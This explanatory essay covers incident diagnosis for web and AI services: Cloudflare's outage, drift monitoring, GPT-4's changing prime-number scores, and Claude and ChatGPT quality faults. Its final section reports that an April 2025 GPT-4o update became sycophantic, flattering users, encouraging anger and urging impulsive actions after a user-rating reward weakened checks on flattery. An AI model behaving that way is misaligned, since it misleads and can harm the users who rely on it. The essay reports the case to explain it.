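Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model reads a list of traits to consider, called features, from a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

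According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began with a database change at 11:05 UTC that let users see details of more tables. The query that built the feature file did not specify a database, so it now returned duplicate entries. The core proxy, which routes traffic, had room for 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200, and the proxy crashed instead of handling the error. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, but doubling alone would not take 60 features past 200. The postmortem gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time when errors reached customers.

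The database change reached the cluster gradually, so a query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good file if it ran elsewhere. Cloudflare's network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which was very unusual for an internal error. Engineers suspected an attack that floods a service with traffic from many machines. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of such attacks, so the suspicion fits Allspaw's third rule. Then the company's status page, which an outside host runs on separate equipment, also failed.

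The table includes symptoms that misled Cloudflare's engineers and two others that could mislead a responder. Cloudflare does not list the tests in the last column, but they follow from the mechanism it describes.

| Symptom | What it suggested | What it meant | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network failed and recovered in turns | An attack in waves | Good and bad files alternated | Whether each failure began when a new file arrived |
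| The status page failed | An attacker had chosen both targets | A coincidence, according to Cloudflare | The outside host's traffic records and error logs |
| Workers KV, a data store, returned errors | A fault or overload in the store | Its requests passed through the failing proxy | A request sent to the store without using the proxy |
| Responses became slow and processors busy | Too much traffic | Debugging tools were adding details to each error | Which programs were using the processors |
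| Customers could not log in after the repair | The repair had failed | Waiting login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard | Whether customers' websites were still returning errors |

The timing of the failures was probably the most useful of these clues. A bad file could cause a new failure only when it reached the machines, whereas an attacker could start and stop a flood at any moment. If several failures in a row had started just after an update, an attack would have been much less likely. From outside, the failures appeared as HTTP 500 errors, which ThousandEyes (2025) interpreted as a server processing fault rather than a network problem. These errors were weaker evidence against an attack, since a flood of requests can also make server software fail.

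The status page's failure seemed to be strong evidence of an attack because the page shared no equipment with Cloudflare, and an attacker who wanted to harm the company might well target both. But the outage itself could also have caused the page to fail, because customers who lose their websites go to the status page, and enough visitors could overload it. Cloudflare does not say why the page failed, so this is only a possibility. The page's traffic records might not have settled the question unless they distinguished customers from an attacker's machines.

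From 11:32 to 13:05, engineers worked mainly on Workers KV, where the trouble first appeared, limiting some accounts and redirecting traffic. At 13:05 they switched Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the core proxy, which reduced the errors. The older version was reading the same bad feature file but gave wrong bot scores instead of crashing, so a responder could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the newer version was defective. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger. It stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

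The successful rollback replaced a file, without reversing the database change or a software release. The team did not have to know why the file was too large. A search for recent changes to the proxy would not have found the cause, which was a change to the permissions on a database several steps away.

### One root cause or several conditions

Engineers disagree about whether an outage like this has a root cause. According to Google's handbook, it does, and responders must find it. In the smart-speaker incident, three mitigations worked, but the team could prevent a recurrence only after it discovered why the speakers were fetching so many files. ITIL, a widely used framework for managing computer services, also calls for identifying and recording the cause of an incident.

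SNAFUcatchers say that none of their three cases had a root cause. In each case, several weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before a minor event combined them. Hochstein makes a related objection to ITIL, that recording a cause and a duration produces data managers can count and plot but discards the details of what made the diagnosis hard.

Cloudflare's outage supports part of this objection. It required the database change, a query that did not name its database, and a proxy that crashed on an oversized file. If any one of them had been missing, the proxy would not have crashed that day. Automation made the outage worldwide by sending the file everywhere within minutes. The usual test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it, and that test does not single out any of the three conditions.

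Which condition counts as the root cause depends on the question. The database change explains why the network failed that morning and not the day before, because the other conditions were already in place. The proxy's handling of the error explains why websites went down when only their bot scores should have suffered. People who name different root causes may be answering different questions, and both can be correct.

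The purpose of the investigation also affects which causes engineers look for. During the outage, responders needed only one condition that they could remove quickly, and they chose the file. Afterwards, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, to add switches that turn features off everywhere, and to review how every part of the proxy handles errors. None of these measures concerns the database change, which suggests that Cloudflare did not see it as the only cause worth fixing. Neither side of the dispute has compared how often outages recur at companies that look for one cause and at those that look for several.

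Preventing the crash would not have been enough. Customers still on the older proxy saw no errors, but the model gave all their traffic a bot score of zero, so those with rules to block bots turned away many real visitors.

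## Machine-learning systems that fail without an error, 2015 to 2024

The bot scores of zero at Cloudflare were a silent failure, because the software returned a score for every request but the score was wrong. Any program can fail this way, but machine-learning systems are especially prone to it. A conventional program often stops when it meets an input its programmers did not anticipate. A trained model multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and almost any numbers produce an answer in the right format. If a weather feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a model that forecasts electricity demand will still return its forecast on time, and health checks based on response times and error codes will pass.

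### Inputs that depend on one another

Engineers use "technical debt" for the extra work that shortcuts in building software cause later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to argue that learned models accumulate it in ways ordinary code does not. One way, which they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that training sets each input's weight based on all the others, so a change in one input can make the other weights wrong.

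Fixing an error in a data source can make a model's predictions worse if the model was trained on data containing the error. Suppose a model forecasts delivery times from a mapping service that reports every distance 25% too long. Deliveries take three minutes per true kilometre, so the model learns 2.4 minutes per reported kilometre, and its forecasts are right. A 10 km trip appears as 12.5 km and gets a forecast of 30 minutes. After the mapping team fixes the error, the same trip appears as 10 km and gets a forecast of 24 minutes. Every forecast is now 20% too short. A responder who asks what changed may never hear of the fix, even though it is the only recent change, because another team made it and recorded it as a repair.

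Sculley and colleagues also describe a company that moves to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model as an extra input. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in. Compilers can list which pieces of code depend on each other, but in 2015 few tools did the same for data. Other teams may also read a model's predictions without telling its owners, so changing the model can cause problems in systems the owners do not know about.

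"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) recommends comparing predictions with outcomes in bulk, where the outcomes are known. If a model marks 3% of payments as fraudulent, about 3% of payments should turn out to be fraudulent. A useless model that predicts the average every time would pass this check, but the paper reports that it is surprisingly good at revealing sudden changes in the world.

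### True answers that arrive late or never

A recommendation system records almost at once whether a user clicked, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its lending model's decisions affect which of the model's mistakes anyone can discover.

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in fields from finance to autonomous vehicles. The most frequent data problem they recorded was late feedback on the models' predictions. One engineer in finance said that feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came, so he had no idea how well his models did on live data. Another had spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand.

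Some faults lower accuracy only a little, which makes them even harder to notice. One engineer recalled a large code change in which the true labels in the training data were reversed. A colleague happened to spot the mistake while reading the code. The engineer thought it would otherwise have been almost impossible to find, because no test would have failed.

### How a drift monitor works

*Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. Many monitors check only the inputs because the right answers are often missing. An engineer saves a reference sample, such as 1,000 orders from the period that supplied the training data. Each day the monitor compares this sample with 1,000 recent orders using a two-sample test. The test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from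 the same source. If that probability, called the p-value, is below a preset threshold such as 5%, the monitor sends an alert.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice for numerical inputs. It compares the share of each sample that lies at or below a value z, does this for every z, and takes the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_live(z)|

Suppose 40% of the reference orders travelled 3 km or less but only 28% of the live orders did, and this is the widest gap at any distance. Then Z is 0.12. With 1,000 orders in each sample, chance produces a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the monitor sends an alert. With 100 orders in each, the cut-off rises to about 0.19 and the same gap triggers no alert. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.02, so a change too small to matter can set off an alert, because the test measures only how sure we can be that something changed.

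A model with 50 inputs needs 50 such tests a day. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an alert requires a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. This limits the chance of any false alert to at most 5% a day, which still allows for false alerts on about 18 days a year. It also raises the cut-off for the gap from 0.06 to about 0.09, so the tests miss some real changes.

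### Which changes the tests detected

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered images of handwritten digits and small photographs in known ways and counted how often various tests detected the changes. The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the probabilities an image classifier gave to each possible label. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. Testing every pixel separately detected 36% and 72%, respectively.

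The table compares the best method with a single joint test, maximum mean discrepancy, on compressed versions of the images. Both used 1,000 images. The figures are averages over runs in which the change affected a tenth, half or all of the images concerned.

| Change | Separate tests on the classifier's outputs | Joint test on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 10% | 7% |
| Moderate noise | 23% | 30% |
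| Heavy noise | 87% | 100% |
| Fewer images of one class | 40% | 30% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 63% |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 97% | 87% |
| Images of one class only, some of them moderately rotated, moved and zoomed | 100% | 100% |

Both methods missed a change in the mix of classes more often than they caught it. In a hospital, such a change might be a disease becoming rarer.

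Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and evaluated it on photographs from the other. The tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the lean made no practical difference to the classifier.

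A model can also become less accurate without any change in its inputs. In a recession, loan applicants may look the same on paper as last year's while more of them default, so no test on the application forms alone will detect the problem.

To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish live examples from reference ones. People labelled the live examples that the second model classified most confidently, and the researchers tested the original classifier on those. This required a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than labelling every example. The method works for photographs, which a person can label in seconds, but not for loans that have not yet fallen due, because nobody knows yet whether they will be repaid.

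### Alerts that engineers ignore

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed complained most about false alerts. Teams often set an alert on every input and output, so one was usually over its limit even when the model was working well. Because real faults are also rare, most alerts would be false even with fairly good tests. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said, "You typically ignore most alerts". He could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Another team put two people on each on-call shift so that a newcomer could learn from a colleague which alerts to act on.

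Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring or silencing alerts after too many false ones. Ignoring any one noisy alert is sensible, but the habit also hides real drops in performance. None of the 18 engineers had found a setting that caught the real problems without overwhelming the team with alerts. Slow drift worried them less than researchers might expect, because many retrained their models often, some daily. Missing or corrupted data caused them more trouble. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and open calls, so the study shows what such work can be like, but not how common each problem is.

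Those experiments and interviews predate ChatGPT, but more recent work describes much the same difficulties. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems in running systems. Respondents reported that thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue, though just over half had three years' experience or less. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), still lists thresholds and alert quality among the challenges. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers still use input drift as a proxy for lost accuracy, even though the two are only weakly correlated. The same drift may also require different responses depending on its cause, such as retraining the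 model if the customers have changed or repairing a corrupt table.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alerts directly by drawing 30 daily batches from the reference data itself, so that every alert was false. The population stability index, a measure that banks often use, sorts values into bins and adds up

(live share − reference share) × ln(live share ÷ reference share)

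over the bins. With ten bins and the usual alert level of 0.2, it raised a false alert on all 30 days when a batch held 50 records, and on 1.6 days on average when it held 200. Fifty records put only about five in each bin, so chance alone makes the bins uneven. Singh's results for other tests are less reliable. For three of them the detailed counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although the text reports that the correction cut false alerts substantially.

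Researchers have tried to build monitors that raise an alert only when a shift in the data harms the model's performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the simplest reason, which is that shifting an input that is pure noise sets off a drift test but should not affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method, D3M, meant to ignore shifts that do not reduce accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates the model's error rate over time and raises an alert when it rises too far above its normal level. The surveys contain no evidence yet that such methods have reduced alert fatigue in working teams.

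### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions released in March and June and seemed to confirm this. For the first edition of the paper, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version scored 97.6% and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

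Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, and they tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On their account, neither version could tell primes from composites, and only the habitual guess had changed.

Testing only on prime numbers can be misleading. Suppose a program answers "prime" to every number in March and "composite" to every number in June. On ten primes, its score falls from 100% to 0%. On ten primes and ten composites, it scores 50% in both months, which correctly reflects that it could not tell primes from composites in either month.

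Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their paper, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The separate scores for primes and composites are more informative than the total. The March score on composites in the table is an estimate from the total that assumes the score on primes stayed at 97.6%.

| Version of GPT-4 | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
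|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" almost regardless of the number, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said. But the March version rejected about 70% of the composites, so it was not just guessing "prime".

The two teams probably got different results for March because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as the March version of GPT-4. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it makes the 84% score weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

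Although the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, its average reply also shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, little more than a yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it mattered little, because even the March version listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou read eight of the March replies and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors.

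Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long and expensive initial training, and companies then adjust its behaviour through frequent, cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a sudden fall in a score is more likely to reflect a change in behaviour than a loss of capability. The coding test in the paper's first edition fits this argument. The June version put extra text around its code, and the researchers counted the reply as a failure because it would not run as it stood. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code was correct. In the revised edition, the code also has to pass a set of tests.

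Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction between changed behaviour and lost capability was little comfort to a company whose product had stopped working. But the distinction affects the remedy. If the behaviour has changed, a new prompt or a program that strips out the extra text may be enough, whereas lost capability would require a different model. To find out which has happened, the company could look for a prompt that makes the new version write out its steps again.

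Reply length would also have made a good alert. A fall from 638 characters to four is obvious on the first day, and a monitor can measure it without knowing which numbers are prime. The alert would have shown that the model had changed, but not whether its answers were worse.

Customers had little other information. Willison (2023) suspected that people were mostly noticing flaws as the novelty wore off, but he complained that nobody could build dependable software on the model without release notes. Developers have since found ways to check for changes themselves. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare text that a service generates at different times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method that requests a single word fragment and records the probabilities the model gave to the candidates. In hourly checks of 189 commercial services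 over more than four months, this method identified 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers replied that they could not discuss them, so a customer who detects a change may still not learn what it was.

### ChatGPT's nonsense, 20 February 2024

On the evening of 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with gibberish, and Gizmodo reported that users were posting screenshots of the replies. To someone reading them, the model itself seemed faulty, and anyone who had followed the argument about GPT-4 might have suspected a bad round of fine-tuning.

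OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) gives a different cause, a bug in an optimisation that OpenAI had introduced that day. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token has a number. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of the bug, the inference kernels, which are the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors, and the model chose slightly wrong numbers. Neighbouring numbers can belong to unrelated fragments, so a slightly wrong number can produce an unrelated piece of text. The model then predicts the next token from text that includes the wrong fragment, so the errors build on each other.

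The fault was thus in the inference software, and the weights could have been undamaged. The gibberish alone could not show which was at fault, since damaged weights can also produce it. Comparing outputs across machines could, because damaged weights would produce nonsense on every machine, while faulty kernels would do so only on some configurations. Only OpenAI could run that comparison, and it did not say in its short account whether it had.

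OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. The diagnosis may have taken longer than that, because engineers may have been working on it before the first notice. They had two advantages, a recent change to suspect and an obvious symptom. If the same kernels had made errors small enough to leave the sentences fluent, users would have seen only slightly more wrong answers.

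## Quality complaints about language models and what caused them, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 some users complained that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The models still wrote fluently, so the problem was harder to notice than the gibberish ChatGPT produced in February 2024. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

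### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The first fault appeared on 5 August, when some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow requests of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers. At first, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

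The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send ten requests each and 0.8% of the requests, or 80, are misrouted. If these are spread at random, about 77 people get a poor answer, nearly all of them only once. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight people get ten poor answers each and everyone else gets none. Those eight would be sure that the model had got worse, and almost everyone they asked would disagree. Anthropic's routing was between these extremes, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

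On 25 August engineers deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers. The model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. The third fault began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), when new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions.

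The dates in the table are for Anthropic's own service. Anthropic reports the processor comparison in the last row, and the other two comparisons follow from its description of the faults.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect on answers | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | The same prompts on both types of server |
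| Wrong TPU configuration | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors | The same model on TPUs and on other chips |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes missing | The same calculation on an ordinary processor, which gave correct results |

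An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers later traced the loss to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified example, one step records the top probability as 0.4010. A later step uses the same value rounded to 0.4004 and discards every token below 0.4010, including the most probable one.

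The new code in August fixed the rounding, so engineers removed the workaround. They had explained the December symptom correctly, but they did not know that the workaround was also masking a defect in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about unlikely candidates, but for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug disappear.

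Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Partial explanations and missing evidence

The company's first public explanation was correct but incomplete. In a notice quoted by Willison, the company said that an update to its inference software had degraded Opus 4.1 for some requests between 25 and 28 August, and that it had reversed the update. The dates and model match the wrong TPU configuration, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 9 September the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two other faults as resolved, one in Sonnet 4 and one in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the second. Before that correction, someone who had complained about Opus 3 could have read the page and concluded that nothing was wrong with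 that model.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model when demand was high. The company denied ever doing this. Outsiders cannot check the denial, but the postmortem gives it some support, because switching to a weaker model to save money would not easily explain the stray Thai characters described there.

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of servers or users. These did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If one wrong token breaks a line of code and the model repairs it two steps later, a benchmark that grades only the finished program records a success, even though the user had to wait for the repair.

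Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. They relied on people who volunteered specific examples. The company proposed better tools for investigating feedback rather than wider access to conversations.

When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Asking "what changed?" helps only if the responder believes the change could produce the symptom, and a routine traffic adjustment seems unlikely to make a model less intelligent.

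### How many answers it takes to see a small fault

Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects few requests barely changes average accuracy, so an evaluation must be large to detect it. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 30% on affected requests. These accuracy figures are invented, because Anthropic has not published its own. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, to 79.6%.

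To compare the model before and after, an engineer grades n answers from each period. A standard approximation for the number needed is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual accuracy and d is the fall in the average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size d. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and that test questions reach the servers by the same routes as users' requests.

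To detect a 0.4-point drop in average accuracy (d = 0.004), the engineer needs about 157,000 graded answers on each side. If 16% of requests are affected, average accuracy falls by 8 points and about 400 answers are enough. The share of affected requests is 20 times larger, so the number of answers needed is smaller by a factor of 20², or 400. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions would therefore have had a fair chance of detecting the misrouting in its worst hour, but almost no chance in the first three weeks.

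Instead of grading more answers, the engineer could have sorted the answers by the type of server that produced them. The comparison would then have been between 80% and 30%, and about a dozen answers from each type would have been enough, though the formula is rough for samples this small. But somebody has to think of sorting by server type. An engineer who also sorts by chip, region, model and software version will find some differences by chance, as happens with a drift monitor that runs 50 tests a day, so a difference found this way needs confirmation on fresh answers.

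The assumption about routes may matter more than the sample size, because test questions that never reach the misconfigured servers can't reveal the fault, however many there are. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

Outsiders run their own tests, which are usually much smaller. In an online discussion about a daily tracker of Claude Code, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench said the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks, once a day. At 80% accuracy, chance would move such a score by up to 11 points in either direction on 95% of days. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. But in the same discussion, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed a fault in the software around the model, which the team had introduced on 26 January 2026 and reversed two days later.

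### What incident records count

Records of serious incidents at AI companies contain few cases like Anthropic's. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers sorted the incidents into four categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common problem |
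|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Requests that timed out |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrongly configured deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong headers on requests |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Trouble during a rollout |

Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the 156 incidents, or 74%, before a customer reported them. At Anthropic, users noticed the faults first, but the two cases are hard to compare. Ranganathan and colleagues list every incident under an error code, and 74% of them under the code for a general server error. Misrouted Claude requests returned worse answers without an error code, so a fault like that would hardly appear in these records. The closest match is a group of about five incidents in which a wrong configuration produced invalid output.

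The sample also excludes incidents with lower severity ratings, and a vague complaint about quality may get a low rating or none. So the 74% describes how well monitoring finds outages and errors, and we can't use it to estimate how often monitoring finds a decline in quality.

The study also cannot show how often several faults occur together, because when an incident had more than one contributing factor, the engineers recorded only the one mentioned first in the written summary. Two engineers who labelled the same incidents agreed about 90% of the time, so they applied this rule consistently, but the labels still omit the other factors.

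### Diagnosing several faults at once

Overlapping faults can make a correct repair look like a failure. Suppose a service normally gets 100 complaints a day, and three faults add 60, 40 and 20, for a total of 220. Engineers repair the fault that causes 40, and complaints fall to 180. If they think it was the only fault, they will expect complaints to return to 100, and may undo the repair because they think they fixed the wrong thing. Repairing the smallest fault first would reduce the total only to 200, and even when nothing has changed, the count differs by at least 20 from one day to the next about a third of the time.

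Checking whether the specific symptom a fault explains has disappeared is more useful than counting total complaints. After Anthropic corrected the TPU configuration, stray Thai characters should have stopped appearing in English answers, even if total complaints kept rising because of the misrouting.

Removing suspected causes one at a time, which AI engineers call *ablation*, can also mislead when causes interact. Suppose either of two lines in a system prompt is enough to make the model rude. Removing either line alone leaves the model rude, so neither looks like a cause. If the rudeness instead requires both lines, removing either one stops it, and whichever the engineer removes first looks like the only cause. Testing every combination would show how the lines interact, but ten lines have 1,024 combinations.

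### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic had overlapping faults again the next spring, this time all in the Claude Code product rather than the servers. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change. The software had worked as intended, so a search for defective code would not have found the cause.

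The bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning began on 26 March, while the lower default effort was still in effect, and lasted until 10 April. A user whose session had sat idle for an hour could have had both problems. If that user was still complaining on 8 April, an investigator could easily have concluded that restoring high effort had not helped.

The last change came on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Because the new model tends to be wordy, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers, which made its code worse. The same line also made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worse, and a decline in two older models on the same day suggests a change in the product. Anybody who first tried Opus 4.7 that day could reasonably have blamed the model, because they had never seen it without the limit.

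Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. It withdrew the line on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,800 graded answers with the line and as many without it, by the formula above, so a small evaluation could easily have missed it. Anthropic does not say how many answers it used.

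Two unrelated experiments kept engineers from reproducing the deletion bug. One was a staff-only trial of message queuing on the servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. An engineer who saw normal behaviour would reasonably doubt the complaint, but the failed attempt to reproduce it was weak evidence because the engineer's copy differed from the customer's in ways nobody had thought relevant. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

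The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave the defective changes to its automated reviewer again, with enough of the surrounding code to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, in code the company already knew was defective. Anthropic did not report how many false warnings either model gave, which would determine how useful the reviewer is on ordinary changes.

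InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later named, although its postmortem does not confirm everything in her report.

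However, visible reasoning was an unreliable measure of how much the model reasoned. Before the postmortem, Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team told users that one recent setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Users who saw less reasoning therefore could not tell whether the model was doing less of it, though it probably was for those on medium effort.

Some complaints remained after the postmortem. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract several of the model's habits and got better results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the script changed several things at once and nobody ran a comparison without it.

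OpenAI's Codex attracted similar complaints in 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large cause and attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller defects and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, says the team missed a fault, shipped on 1 October 2025, in a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with measurements and steps to reproduce it, and says it was fixed the next day. This is his own account, and he does not claim that the fault explains all the complaints. But a conclusion of several small causes is hard to test, because finding a few real defects can make the search seem complete.

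### The flattering GPT-4o update

Some complaints were about a model's character rather than its competence. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

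OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had been that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

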